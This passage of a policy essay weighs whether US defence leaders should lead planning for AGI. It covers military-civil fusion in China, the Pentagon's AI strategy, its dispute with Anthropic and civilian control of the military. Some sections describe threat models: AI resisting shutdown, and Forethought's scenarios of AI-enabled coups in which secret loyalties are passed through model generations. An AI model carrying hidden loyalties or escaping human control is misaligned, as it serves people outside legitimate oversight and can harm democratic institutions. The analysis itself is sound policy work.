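A third member of that office came from the party commission for "military-civil fusion", the policy of sharing technology, people, money and facilities between the civilian economy and the armed forces. For example, a university might do research that an arms maker can use, or the army might buy drones from a private company. Xi made fusion a national strategy in 2015 and became chair of the new commission in 2017.

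Under this policy, an outsider can learn little from a project's civilian label about where its results will go. If the science ministry funded work on AGI, the army could expect to benefit without leading the programme or appearing in its budget. A Chinese company would also find it much harder than Anthropic did to refuse the military's terms, because it could not count on independent courts or an opposition party for help.

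Elsa Kania and Lorand Laskai argued in *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021) that the fusion policy was partly an aspiration, and that Chinese leaders pursued it because their defence industry was too cut off from commercial technology. They would not need a national strategy to join the two sectors if these were already joined, so the policy does not show that the army secretly runs everything. The United States also tries to bring commercial technology into defence when the Pentagon buys commercial AI, though American companies have far more freedom to refuse.

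China's public work on AI rules comes mainly from party and civilian bodies, with the army alongside them. The party holds this arrangement together because it has authority over both the civilian bodies and the army. The nearest American equivalent to the party's position is the White House, so the Chinese arrangement doesn't support very well the argument, sometimes made, that military-civil fusion is a reason to put the Pentagon in charge of American planning.

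Fusion also makes it harder for a committee drawn entirely from the Pentagon to assess China. Analysts who studied only Chinese military programmes would miss the companies and universities that build the models. Commerce officials know about chips and export licences, and diplomats know the ministries, so both could help to supply the missing knowledge.

### The Qiushi essay

Senator Banks asked the Pentagon how Chinese officials think about AGI and its risks, and part of the answer has been published. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, ran an essay called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival.

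Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026). The Institute's directors sent Burnham a similar warning the same month. Officials in London and party writers in Beijing therefore share at least one fear, which weakens the assumption that China would race ahead without worrying about losing control.

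The essay is still limited evidence. Editors of a party journal choose their words carefully, and an essay about global governance may be partly an attempt to influence foreign governments. The essay also does not bind the Central Military Commission. An American committee would need people who read party journals to recognise that it should ask whether Chinese commanders share the fear, and intelligence reports to find the answer.

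## Would defence leaders plan better?

The Pentagon is well placed to find out what Chinese commanders think about AGI. It also has long experience of running war games, buying expensive technology and keeping secrets. But a plan for AGI must also cover jobs, hospitals and accidents at American companies, which defence officials have little experience of. Their record in 2026 also suggests they are much keener to adopt AI quickly than to study what could go wrong with it.

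### RAND's five problems

The best-known list of what AGI could do to national security comes from RAND, a non-profit research organisation. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems*, presented it to a Senate subcommittee that March. Senator Rounds was in the chair, and he introduced his bill for an AGI committee four months later. Mitre asked what the government would do if a company announced a model that could do the work of a million of the best programmers "at the touch of a button". He described five problems:

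- AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon, such as a cyberattack that leaves its victim unable to strike back.
- It might shift the balance of power more gradually, in favour of the countries that adopt it best.
- It might teach people without expertise to make dangerous weapons.
- It might act independently, and in the extreme resist attempts to turn it off.
- The race to build it might make countries so nervous that they start a conflict, even if AGI itself is still far off.

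The first two are close to the Pentagon's normal work. The third is at least as much a job for the police and health officials, and the fourth would probably begin inside a company. The fifth is awkward for any defence ministry because its own preparations could alarm the other side.

Mitre wanted the "national security community" to plan, which includes diplomats and the Energy and Homeland Security departments as well as the Pentagon. He did not ask for the Pentagon to lead, and his one specific suggestion for it was to check its next National Defense Strategy against the five problems.

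His list also leaves out most of civilian life, since his subject was security. In a later paper, RAND (2026) described military power as one of five races in AI. Another was the race to adopt AI across the economy. The paper argued that the value of AI will depend on how much benefit remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption. The committee's duties under section 1535 look narrow compared with a list that includes those harms.

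| What a plan for AGI has to cover | What section 1535 asks for |
|---|---|
| A sudden decisive weapon | Forecasts, studies of rivals and defences against their AI |
| Shifts in national power | The military side, but not trade or economic growth |
| Non-experts who make weapons | Nothing specific, since the duties on threats concern rival countries |
| AI that escapes human control | Human override of the Pentagon's own systems, but not of companies' models |
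| Instability caused by a race | Studies of what rivals are building, but not of how they see American plans |
| Jobs and wages | Nothing |
| Accidents in schools, hospitals and other public services | Nothing |

Congress can't fairly be blamed for asking one department to plan for itself. The gaps would be harmless if other bodies were filling them, and the Super Intelligence Force has passed some of the questions to the Labor Department and the President's science advisers. But nobody is responsible for coordinating their work. If the Pentagon forecasts AGI within five years and the Labor Department assumes twenty, each plan could look sensible, but the two wouldn't work together as a national plan.

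### A Manhattan Project for AGI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would race to acquire AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk. The commission described AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. It also wanted the Pentagon to make the project a national priority. The Washington Times (2024) described the aim as AI that surpasses anything China has created.

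The commission reasons that if AGI gives its first owner a lasting advantage, the United States must get it first, and that companies may not move fast enough without public money. Both points are open to doubt. Mitre told the senators that, historically, adopting a new technology well has mattered more than inventing it first. Companies have been spending enormous sums without a government project.

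Accepting the argument doesn't require putting the Pentagon in charge of planning. In proposing a programme to build AGI, the commission assumed that racing is wise, but planners should first ask whether it is. The commission's chosen precedent doesn't support Pentagon control either, since Congress took atomic energy away from the Army soon after the war. If the government did build AGI, the Energy Department would have a reasonable claim to run the project because it already oversees the laboratories that design nuclear weapons.

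### What the Pentagon does well

Defence leaders have an advantage in studying rivals, because the NSA is inside their department and the under secretary for intelligence sits on the Steering Committee. But in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a memorandum of 5 June known as NSPM-11, President Trump gave the main job of studying foreign AI to the director of national intelligence and told the director to make it a priority. The work covers other countries' AI policies and weapons, as well as threats to the American economy. A Commerce official with the right clearance could use the results as easily as a general could. So the need for intelligence is a good reason to involve the intelligence agencies, but a weak reason to let the Pentagon lead.

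The argument from experience is better. Military planners spend much of their careers preparing for wars that may never happen, and they test their plans in games where somebody plays the enemy. This habit suits planning for AGI, because nobody can wait for good data about it. Civilian departments do less of this, though they could hire people who do. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, for example, combines gaming with research by economists, political scientists, strategists and technologists. Including economists makes planners more likely to consider how AGI would affect wages.

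The Pentagon's most prominent attempt to look ahead this year, Project Meridian, is less impressive. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the study of future warfare on 30 September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Project Meridian*, reported that Hegseth assigned it to Elon Musk, the arms entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and Newt Gingrich, a former speaker of the House, and gave them 120 days to finish it. Musk's and Luckey's companies sell to the Pentagon. Turse (2026), in *Pete Hegseth’s Military of the Future*, argued that Hegseth was inviting conflicts of interest.

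If the 120 days run from the announcement, the study is due on 28 January, three days before the AGI report. Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk to Co-Lead US Project on Future of Warfare* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, supervises the study. He is also a member of the Steering Committee, so he could pass useful ideas between the two groups. But Hegseth chose three outsiders and set a four-month deadline, which counts slightly against the claim that the department has an unmatched staff of patient long-range planners.

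Money is a clearer advantage for defence leaders. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to use their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Companies have a strong incentive to answer questions from a customer that large. However, the Steering Committee controls none of that money, and a department that has committed to a product may not want to hear that it is dangerous. The Pentagon has also never passed a financial audit (Fortune, 2026), which would make the cost of any plan harder to check, though it has no bearing on the Pentagon's forecasts.

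The Pentagon and the NSA are also good at protecting secrets, which matters because a stolen model is as useful to the thief as to its maker. In NSPM-11, Trump told both, along with the Energy Department and the director of national intelligence, to offer AI companies help with security. They could share warnings about threats, stage mock attacks, help vet staff and protect data centres. The Energy Department is civilian and has guarded nuclear secrets for decades. An AGI planning body could get this help whichever part of government it belonged to.

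### The yearly defence bill

Supporters of defence leadership can also argue that because Congress passes the NDAA every year, legislators can correct a mistake twelve months later, which they can rarely do with other laws. Basumallik and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons. In the act for fiscal 2024, Congress required a briefing whenever the Pentagon changed its directive on them. A year later it also required annual reports on the weapons the department approves and deploys. The act for fiscal 2026 requires notice within 30 days when officials waive the directive's rules. Legislators could gradually improve a planning committee for AGI in the same way.

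But the bill also covers agencies outside the Pentagon. In 2018 Congress used it to stop the whole government from buying equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and to create the independent National Security Commission on AI. Congress could use the bill to set up a civilian AGI committee too, although the armed services committees would probably want to keep control of the subject.

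The large number of reports weakens this form of oversight. Fortune, citing GAO, reported that Congress required about 1,400 from the Pentagon in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. Michael told an audience that officials now use AI to write such reports far more quickly. That may be fine for routine reports, such as a list of spare parts, but a report on AGI is useful mainly because senior people have to argue about it, and a chatbot can produce a passable draft without that argument.

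### Speed and "imperfect alignment"

On 9 January 2026, three weeks after Congress created the Steering Committee, Hegseth issued a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). He told the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" force. The strategy's statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" has drawn particular attention. Alignment is how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what the people responsible for it intend.

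A sensible reading of this is that no AI system is perfectly aligned, so an army that waited for perfection would never use one. If a tool that predicts aircraft part failures is sometimes wrong, mechanics can check its advice, and delaying its use does real harm. The strategy was also mostly about existing software.

But Hegseth applied the sentence to military AI in general, not just to low-risk uses. That includes a project to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. The more a system can do by itself, the more damage a misalignment can cause and the less time people have to notice it. A planner for AGI would want to know when the balance between speed and alignment changes. Hegseth told the whole department that the balance favours speed, and the Steering Committee's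 members work for him.

He backed the sentence with specific orders. Officials must be able to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute, and Hegseth listed testing and evaluation among the possible "blockers". The AI office must report how fast its projects move. He did not ask for a comparable measure of how often systems fail, and the public text does not mention AGI or the Steering Committee.

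Basumallik and colleagues saw a conflict between Hegseth's strategy and another part of the defence act for fiscal 2026. Congress told the Pentagon that, when it writes security rules for AI contractors, it must weigh how much the rules would reduce security risks against how much they would slow AI down. The strategy suggested that Hegseth had already decided which mattered more. Basumallik and colleagues concluded that legislators might have to be "dogged" to get a real comparison.

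Trump's June memorandum, NSPM-11, was more careful. It also calls for faster adoption, but it requires military and intelligence agencies to make sure their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and to prioritise research on those qualities. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it, and asks for standard testing methods and a range where agencies can try systems out. This is a better basis for AGI planning than the January strategy. Because it came from the White House, it is modest evidence that defence leaders plan better when somebody outside their department sets the requirements.

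Trump addressed the memorandum to fifteen officials, including the treasury and energy secretaries, but not to the secretaries of commerce, labor or health. Leaving those three out is natural in a document about military and intelligence uses of AI, but it would be a serious omission in a plan for AGI.

### The responsible-AI audit

The Pentagon has an office for the safe use of AI, the Responsible AI Division, which is part of the Chief Digital and AI Office. On 14 October 2026, GAO published an audit of the division's work. The audit is probably the best available evidence of how the department treats a long-term safety job when nobody is pressing it to act.

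GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* describes how the Pentagon listed 64 tasks in 2022 for putting its ethical principles for AI into practice. By April 2026, 29 were still incomplete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), which cites the audit. Officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the division's seven vacant posts during the AI office's reorganisation.

The history of the Responsible AI Working Council is even more relevant to the Steering Committee. The council brings together people from across the department to solve shared problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025 because officials prioritized other work, including a set of tools for generative AI. During those months, staff from four parts of the department ran into problems that the council might have helped with. The council has resumed meeting but still has no charter, and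 the auditors warned that it could lapse again.

The lapse began before Trump took office, so one administration's politics can't explain it. It looks more like an ordinary failure of a busy organisation, and the Steering Committee's members are much busier than the council's. However, Congress gave the committee two protections that the council lacked: a minimum number of meetings and a report due by a set date.

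In the audit, GAO surveyed ten parts of the department about one use of AI each, and nine had set up oversight bodies or taken steps to do so. But according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), four said their system had no requirements that matched the department's responsible-AI principles, and three weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor its output. The ten cases can't represent the 378 uses the department had reported. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to write a charter and to deal with the staffing problem.

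In May 2025 Hegseth also ordered the office that independently tests other kinds of weapons to shrink from 126 civilian posts to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing later recovered in part, but if the Steering Committee recommends careful testing of advanced AI, the Pentagon may still not have enough people to do it.

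### Moving and relabelling the AI office

Until August 2025 the chief digital and AI officer reported to the deputy secretary of defense. Hegseth's team then made the office report to Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Plumb and Horowitz (2025), in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, called this a demotion. They argued that it would add bureaucracy and lead officers to see AI as a research project when they should be using it. Both are former Pentagon officials, and Plumb used to run the AI office, so she has an obvious attachment to its old rank. The office disagrees. Its acting second-in-command, Andrew Mapes, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change had let it move "much more quickly".

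The two sides disagree about which arrangement is faster, but neither emphasizes the effect on planning. The move put two members of the Steering Committee, the AI chief and the under secretary for research, in the same chain of command. If they disagree about a danger, the AI chief, who knows more about AI, will be contradicting his boss.

The change from "artificial" to "super" intelligence reached the Pentagon in the autumn. Terrill (2026), in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*, reported that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. Relabelling the AI office's work does not fill its vacancies, and it may make AGI planning harder, since officials now have to call ordinary software "super intelligence" and need another term for what the committee is supposed to forecast.

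### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" clause in the January strategy also led to a dispute with Anthropic, one of the Pentagon's main AI suppliers. The company's terms prohibited using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 24 February Hegseth met Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, and gave him three days to drop the limits. Amodei refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a "significant supply chain risk", and three days later his staff ordered Claude's removal within 180 days.

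Anthropic said the two exceptions were narrow and had not slowed the armed forces' use of its models. It said that today's AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons without proper oversight, and that it had offered to work with the Pentagon to make such systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted. The company supported every other lawful use, according to its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth*.

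Pentagon officials did not trust Anthropic to keep its product working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) summarises, from the court's opinion, a memorandum in which Michael gave their reasons. He wrote that Anthropic could change the model's safeguards and that one of its executives had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael feared that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

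Courts have so far split on the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic. In August a federal court in California set one aside. On 25 September a panel of the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a broader law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that its motives did not matter. Judge Henderson, in dissent, thought Congress had meant the law for saboteurs, not for a contractor that openly enforces the limits in its contract.

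In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it.

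The Pentagon's worry was reasonable, because a commander can't depend on a tool that its maker may alter or withhold during an operation. Trump addressed this worry in a general policy in June, NSPM-11, which requires agencies to make sure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or materially change an AI system the armed forces rely on. Anthropic's worry was reasonable too, since the people who build a model usually know best where it fails. According to ASIS International, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that Congress could have avoided the quarrel by writing rules for autonomous weapons and surveillance itself.

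The way Hegseth acted is better evidence about planning than who was right. The judges in the majority wrote that he made a "clean break" to avoid the delay and expense of examining each use of Claude. The law may allow that, but AGI planning consists of working out in detail which uses are dangerous, and Hegseth skipped this for a model that his own staff and contractors were already using. He also undermined his own strategy, because he wanted the newest models within 30 days and excluded a leading supplier of them.

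Defence leaders now have an awkward relationship with a company whose knowledge they need but can't demand. Michael, who wrote the case against Anthropic, also leads the Super Intelligence Force's work on incident reporting. But some cooperation has continued. Anthropic later told the NSA about its discoveries in cryptography.

### Planning for a contest

Critics of defence leadership worry that military planners will see AGI as a race against China. The January strategy supports this worry. In it, Hegseth called military AI "a race for the foreseeable future" and wrote of an "AI arms race". If Chinese commanders reason as he did about imperfect alignment, each side will hurry because the other is hurrying, and both will deploy systems they don't fully control. Mitre warned that countries' beliefs about AGI could matter as much as the technology, because a government that thinks its rival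 is about to win may act first.

RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest risks lie in the ambiguous period before AGI exists. If they do, a race could do its worst damage without anyone winning it. Planners would then need to study how American projects look to the Chinese government, which section 1535 does not require.

However, civilians are just as capable of thinking this way. A congressional advisory body, not the Pentagon, proposed the Manhattan Project for AGI. CAISI's early public reports were all about Chinese models. Defence institutions can also cooperate with rivals when their leaders want them to. Under the Nunn–Lugar programme, which began as an amendment to the yearly defence bill, the Pentagon paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the former Soviet Union. Basumallik and colleagues describe the programme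 as one of the most successful efforts ever made to stop the spread of weapons.

Some military writers also take the dangers of AGI seriously. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article published by the Marine Corps University, urges the "Free World" to win the race but warns that the winner would still face existential risks. It proposes that the military profession advise policymakers, companies and universities about those risks. The case for this advisory role is more convincing than the case for having the military lead the planning.

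Competition with China is a real part of the problem, so a plan that ignored it would be naive. But the other parts need senior officials responsible for them too. A committee of thirteen defence leaders will include several people responsible for beating China, but nobody responsible for hospitals, for example.

### Do civilian departments have more capacity?

Defence leaders would not generally plan better than civilian ones, but civilian departments have weaknesses too. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs a large hospital system, had yet to carry out 26 of GAO's recommendations on managing its information technology when GAO testified about the department's use of AI in 2025. In April 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* advised federal agencies to start collecting and applying the lessons of their AI purchases. CISA is short of staff. A civilian committee drawn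 from departments like these could easily end up with the same part-time staff and vague conclusions that people fear from a Pentagon committee.

CAISI is the main exception, because it has tested unreleased models. But it is a small unit of testers, and nobody has asked it to forecast what AGI would do to the army or the economy.

The Pentagon is far bigger, but its size can be a poor guide to how well it plans. It lost about 78,000 civilian jobs in 2025, roughly a tenth of the total, and had no plan for reviewing the effects, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. It also hasn't finished identifying its AI workers. GAO recommended that it assign somebody to do this, and earlier recommendations on the AI workforce were still open in May 2026. The Pentagon's use of AI is also harder for outsiders to judge because, as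 GAO noted, it is exempt from submitting the inventories of AI uses that civilian agencies must submit.

In NSPM-11 Trump asked the Office of Personnel Management, a civilian agency, to start building a reserve of AI experts from outside government who could help with national security problems when needed. If these experts are available in practice, the office could lend them to the Pentagon or to civilian agencies, and the shortage of experts would no longer be much of an argument for or against putting the Pentagon in charge.

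Subject knowledge is harder to bring in from outside. The Labor Department may have few people who understand AGI, but it has many who understand what happens to a town when a large employer closes. The Pentagon has people who know how an enemy might use a new weapon. An AI expert could start working with either group within weeks, but neither group could quickly learn what the other knows.

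## Would defence leadership weaken democratic control?

Some people object to defence leadership because it could leave voters and their representatives with less control, even if defence officials plan well. The people who plan for AGI will influence what the armed forces buy, who can give orders to very capable machines and how much the public learns about them.

The United States has never had a serious attempt at a military coup, but almost every defense secretary since the 1940s has taken office worried that officers had gained too much influence under the previous secretary (Peter Feaver and Richard Kohn, *Civil-Military Relations in the United States*, 2021). The usual danger is that officers steer decisions that belong to elected leaders. AGI could also make a coup easier, because it could replace the people whose refusal would stop one.

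### Huntington and Feaver

In *The Soldier and the State* (1957), the political scientist Samuel Huntington proposed that elected leaders decide whom to fight, when to fight and how much to spend. Officers would obey, and in return the leaders would let them run operations and tactics according to their professional judgement.

This bargain depends on being able to tell policy from method, which AGI would make harder. Suppose the Army wanted to replace the guards at its bases with armed robots. An officer could reasonably call that a choice of equipment and expect politicians to stay out of it. But it would also change how many people had to cooperate before someone could misuse the weapons, and elected leaders ought to decide that. A committee of officers and defence officials that followed Huntington might settle such questions without noticing that they were political.

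Feaver's own theory fits the Steering Committee better. He borrowed the idea of a principal and an agent from economics. The principal, such as a homeowner, wants a job done, and the agent, such as a builder, does it and usually knows more about it. In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver treats civilian leaders as the principal and the military as the agent, and argues that the military's obedience depends partly on whether officers expect civilians to catch and punish misbehaviour.

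An agent is "working" when doing what the principal wants and "shirking" when doing something else. The Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* explains that the principal's main decision is how closely to check on the agent. Checking takes time and effort, so principals do less of it when it takes more of both, and agents can then shirk with less risk.

By this standard, the Steering Committee is hard to check because it can meet in private. Congress also attached no penalty to a late or empty report, although legislators could still cut the Pentagon's budget. Even without a plot, busy members could avoid questions that would embarrass their own services, and Congress would struggle to notice.

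Experts can also shirk by offering too few choices. Generals often say that they give the President their "best military advice", and Feaver and Kohn warn that civilians can hear this as a threat. The phrase implies that there is one best answer, so a President who rejects it looks reckless if the advice leaks. But professionals often disagree, as they did in 2006, when some distinguished officers advised President George W. Bush to send more troops to Iraq and others advised against it.

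Forecasts of AGI are far less certain than advice about troop numbers, so elected leaders need to see several plans and the assumptions behind each. According to the text of section 1535 in AGORA, Congress asked for one policy and one strategy for the Pentagon's own use of AI, and for "options" only on how to defend against rivals' AI.

Feaver and Kohn accept that military expertise is indispensable, but they argue that civilians have "a right to be wrong" because voters choose them and can remove them. Expertise therefore entitles defence leaders to be heard, but it doesn't settle who should decide.

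### Machines that can't refuse

Both theories are about human officers, who swear an oath to the Constitution and have careers and consciences. *Principled Agents* (2017), an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, adds the culture of each armed service to Feaver's theory. An AI system would have none of these unless somebody designed them in.

An AI system may appear to strengthen civilian control, because it could record everything it did and wouldn't delay its work out of dislike for the President. Checking would become easier and shirking rarer.

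But Feaver was mainly concerned with whether soldiers obey civilians, and his theory helps less when the civilian giving the orders is the problem. Feaver and Kohn call the voters the ultimate principal, so a soldier who refuses to help an official overturn an election is still serving the voters. A machine that obeyed that official perfectly would help the official act against them.

Designers could build military AI to refuse some orders, but they would have to decide which. The National Defense University's discussion questions for officers distinguish illegal orders, on which officers have clear guidance, from merely unwise ones, on which they have much less. An AI system that refused unwise orders would take away elected leaders' right to be wrong, but if it refused no orders at all, one check on illegal orders would disappear.

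The people who will give the orders shouldn't settle this alone. They know the most about how commands work in a war, so planners should consult them. But they also have an obvious reason to prefer obedient machines.

### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes in detail how AI could help a small group take over a country. Even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to run the ministries and workers to keep the economy going, and they fall if enough of these people refuse. AI that surpassed the best human experts and could control robots might do all of this work instead.

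Forethought, a research organisation, describes three ways AI could help somebody seize power. The most open is for a leader to insist that AI systems obey him personally. A president could cite his role as commander in chief and ask for military robots to follow both the law and his orders, without anyone specifying which comes first. During a crisis, officials might deploy the robots before settling that question.

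A subtler possibility is that AI systems could have a secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could have its current systems build this loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones. The armed forces might eventually buy weapons that passed every test but would still obey someone outside the chain of command.

The other possibility is that a few officials or executives have exclusive access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, designing weapons or planning a political campaign. They could use it to take over other people's military robots, or to weaken courts and elections gradually without any fighting.

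A coup may not require much force. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and some needed only a few battalions because the plotters kept other units from intervening. So automating even a small part of an army could create a risk of a coup. Mature democracies have rarely had coups, largely because their soldiers stay loyal and expect other soldiers to do the same.

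The danger also doesn't depend on AI malfunctioning, because a system could work reliably while following the wrong person's orders. The Steering Committee must assess whether humans could override the Pentagon's AI, but Congress didn't ask it to assess which humans could do so, or how many would have to agree. Its members could choose to cover these questions under their duty to prevent misuse.

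Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high", which is hard to justify for something that has never happened. The argument depends on AI far more capable than today's and, in several versions, on armies giving weapons to machines that need no human operators. Generals have strong reasons to be careful about that. Forethought also accepted in 2025 that, with the technology of the time, it would be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing.

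Even so, planners should take the argument seriously. Their job is to think about systems that don't exist yet, and many of the precautions take little effort. Armies should want to know who can command their robots even if they don't fear a coup. Forethought admits that a determined leader could remove some of the safeguards, but they might still deter people who would be tempted only by an easy opportunity.

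### Would civilian planners be safer?

Forethought identifies three groups as most likely to stage such a coup: leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. The first two groups are mostly civilians. In one of its hypothetical scenarios, the head of a government AI project seizes power partly because he fears what the Pentagon would do with his technology. In another, a head of state puts all advanced AI under a new agency and uses it to win elections, spy on the public and eventually dissolve the legislature.

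Moving AGI planning from the Pentagon to the Commerce Department would not prevent either problem. The secretaries of defense and commerce both answer to the President, so a President who wanted personally loyal AI systems could press either of them. Civilian departments have also used their power abruptly. The Brennan Center complained of this after the Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models.

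Still, defence leadership carries its own danger, because the same people would write the rules for military AI, buy it and command it. A Commerce official who wrote bad rules would need another department's cooperation before those rules could give anyone control of an army.

Most of the remedies Forethought proposes would spread control. Orders to large groups of armed robots could pass through several human officers or need approval from several senior officials, and a court might be able to veto them. Several AI developers could supply the software, so that a flaw or secret loyalty in one product wouldn't affect every weapon. The Pentagon's agreements with several AI companies are a small step in this direction.

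Defence leaders would have to help write such rules, because outsiders know too little about how commands are passed on in battle. Somebody outside the department should then have to approve the rules.

### Secrecy

In Feaver's terms, secrecy makes checking harder. If officials classify a forecast of AGI, independent scientists can't find the mistakes in it. If they classify the rules for overriding a weapon, voters can't tell whether such rules exist. Defence ministries classify a great deal for good reasons, but they can easily extend the habit to information that is only embarrassing.

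Some findings are dangerous to publish. A good study of how somebody might take over the Army's robots would also show people how to do it, and a list of weak points in the data centres that hold the strongest models would help attackers in the same way. A committee that had to publish everything would probably avoid writing down its most useful conclusions.

Forethought has a good way to approach this question: ask how many separate groups can see a secret. A dangerous capability available to everyone would help terrorists and hostile states, but giving it to one person or office would make a coup much easier. Sharing it with several trusted bodies keeps both risks lower. Forethought would share information too dangerous to publish with groups including officials, independent auditors, staff of the AI project and legislators from all the major parties. The public would get a version with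 the dangerous parts removed.

A legal duty to send findings to Congress would allow a great deal of secrecy about weapons and still prevent one department from keeping a finding to itself. The duty would be equally relevant to civilian bodies. White House officials reportedly halted the Commerce Department's public reports on AI models with an instruction, and a legal duty to report to Congress would have been harder to suspend.

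### The armed forces at home

Since 1878 US law has generally barred the Army from enforcing civilian law unless Congress or the Constitution allows it. Planning for AGI could create pressure to relax that rule. Planners might have to consider riots after mass layoffs, attacks on data centres or a runaway model that disrupts hospitals. People tend to plan with the resources they control, so the defence committee would naturally ask what troops could do. Its members include the vice chief of the National Guard Bureau, whose forces often respond to domestic emergencies.

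Surveillance is a more immediate worry, because AI can already sort through huge amounts of personal data. It was one of the two uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, proposed banning the Pentagon from using AI for domestic mass surveillance or to launch nuclear weapons, according to her office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026). Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, later introduced a similar bill that would also ban most fully autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

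Legislators have had the same concern about intelligence chiefs. A section of an intelligence bill in the U.S. Congress denies the director of national intelligence any police powers, subpoena powers or "internal security functions". That director now also leads the Super Intelligence Force's work on domestic subjects. Coordinating policy is very different from policing, but legislators have reason to watch for signs that the coordination is becoming policing.

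The Steering Committee's narrow mandate leaves gaps in national planning, but it also gives democratic control some protection. If Congress filled the gaps by giving the same committee more duties, defence officials would be planning for much of civilian life. Congress should assign the extra subjects to other departments if it wants a broader plan and a limited military role at home.

### How much can the armed services committees see?

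Defenders of the present arrangement can fairly reply that the Pentagon is one of the most closely supervised parts of the government. Civilians run it, and the armed services committees have experienced staff and write a major law about it every year. In May and June 2026, before the Senate committee drafted that year's law, five senators introduced bills on military AI. Just Security, a law and policy journal, called the bills, taken together, one of the first serious attempts in Congress to set safeguards for military AI.

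A legislature supervises a defence department less effectively when the two don't get on, because officials who resent supervision may disclose only what the law requires. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements and frustration between Congress and the Pentagon.

The armed services committees are also likely to ask a limited range of questions. The Senate referred Rounds's original bill only to its Armed Services Committee, according to the U.S. Senate text, and the final law keeps the report within the defence committees. Their members know a lot about ships and missiles, but they have less reason to ask how AGI would affect office workers, or whether a company should have to report a model that escapes. If the Pentagon puts its best forecast in the classified annex, legislators who work on labour or health may never learn that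 it exists.

Other committees would have their own biases. Legislators who oversee commerce, for example, may be too eager to protect American AI companies. This is a reason to have more than one committee read the report.

The Brennan Center points out that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models, and perhaps license them. Such a body would be harder to silence than a small unit inside the Commerce Department. It would still depend on Congress for money, and on the President if he appointed its leaders.

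### Ways to share control

One proposal is a permanent hub to bring the agencies together. It came out of a meeting of about 80 people from government, industry, universities and civil society at the US Capitol in September 2025. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) summarises the discussion and suggests modelling the hub partly on the National Counterterrorism Center, which combines intelligence about terrorism from across the government. The AI hub would gather warnings, run exercises and coordinate emergency responses, but it wouldn't direct AI development.

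The Super Intelligence Force already does some coordinating, but a hub created by law would be more secure. A hub modelled closely on the counterterrorism centre would leave an intelligence chief in charge, because that centre belongs to the office of the director of national intelligence. Congress could avoid that by giving the hub two leaders, one of them from a civilian department.

The participants also doubted that the government could build AGI in a secret, centralised project. If it tried anyway, the planners would need much stronger supervision. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or block major steps, such as training a new model. The paper takes no position on whether the project would be wise.

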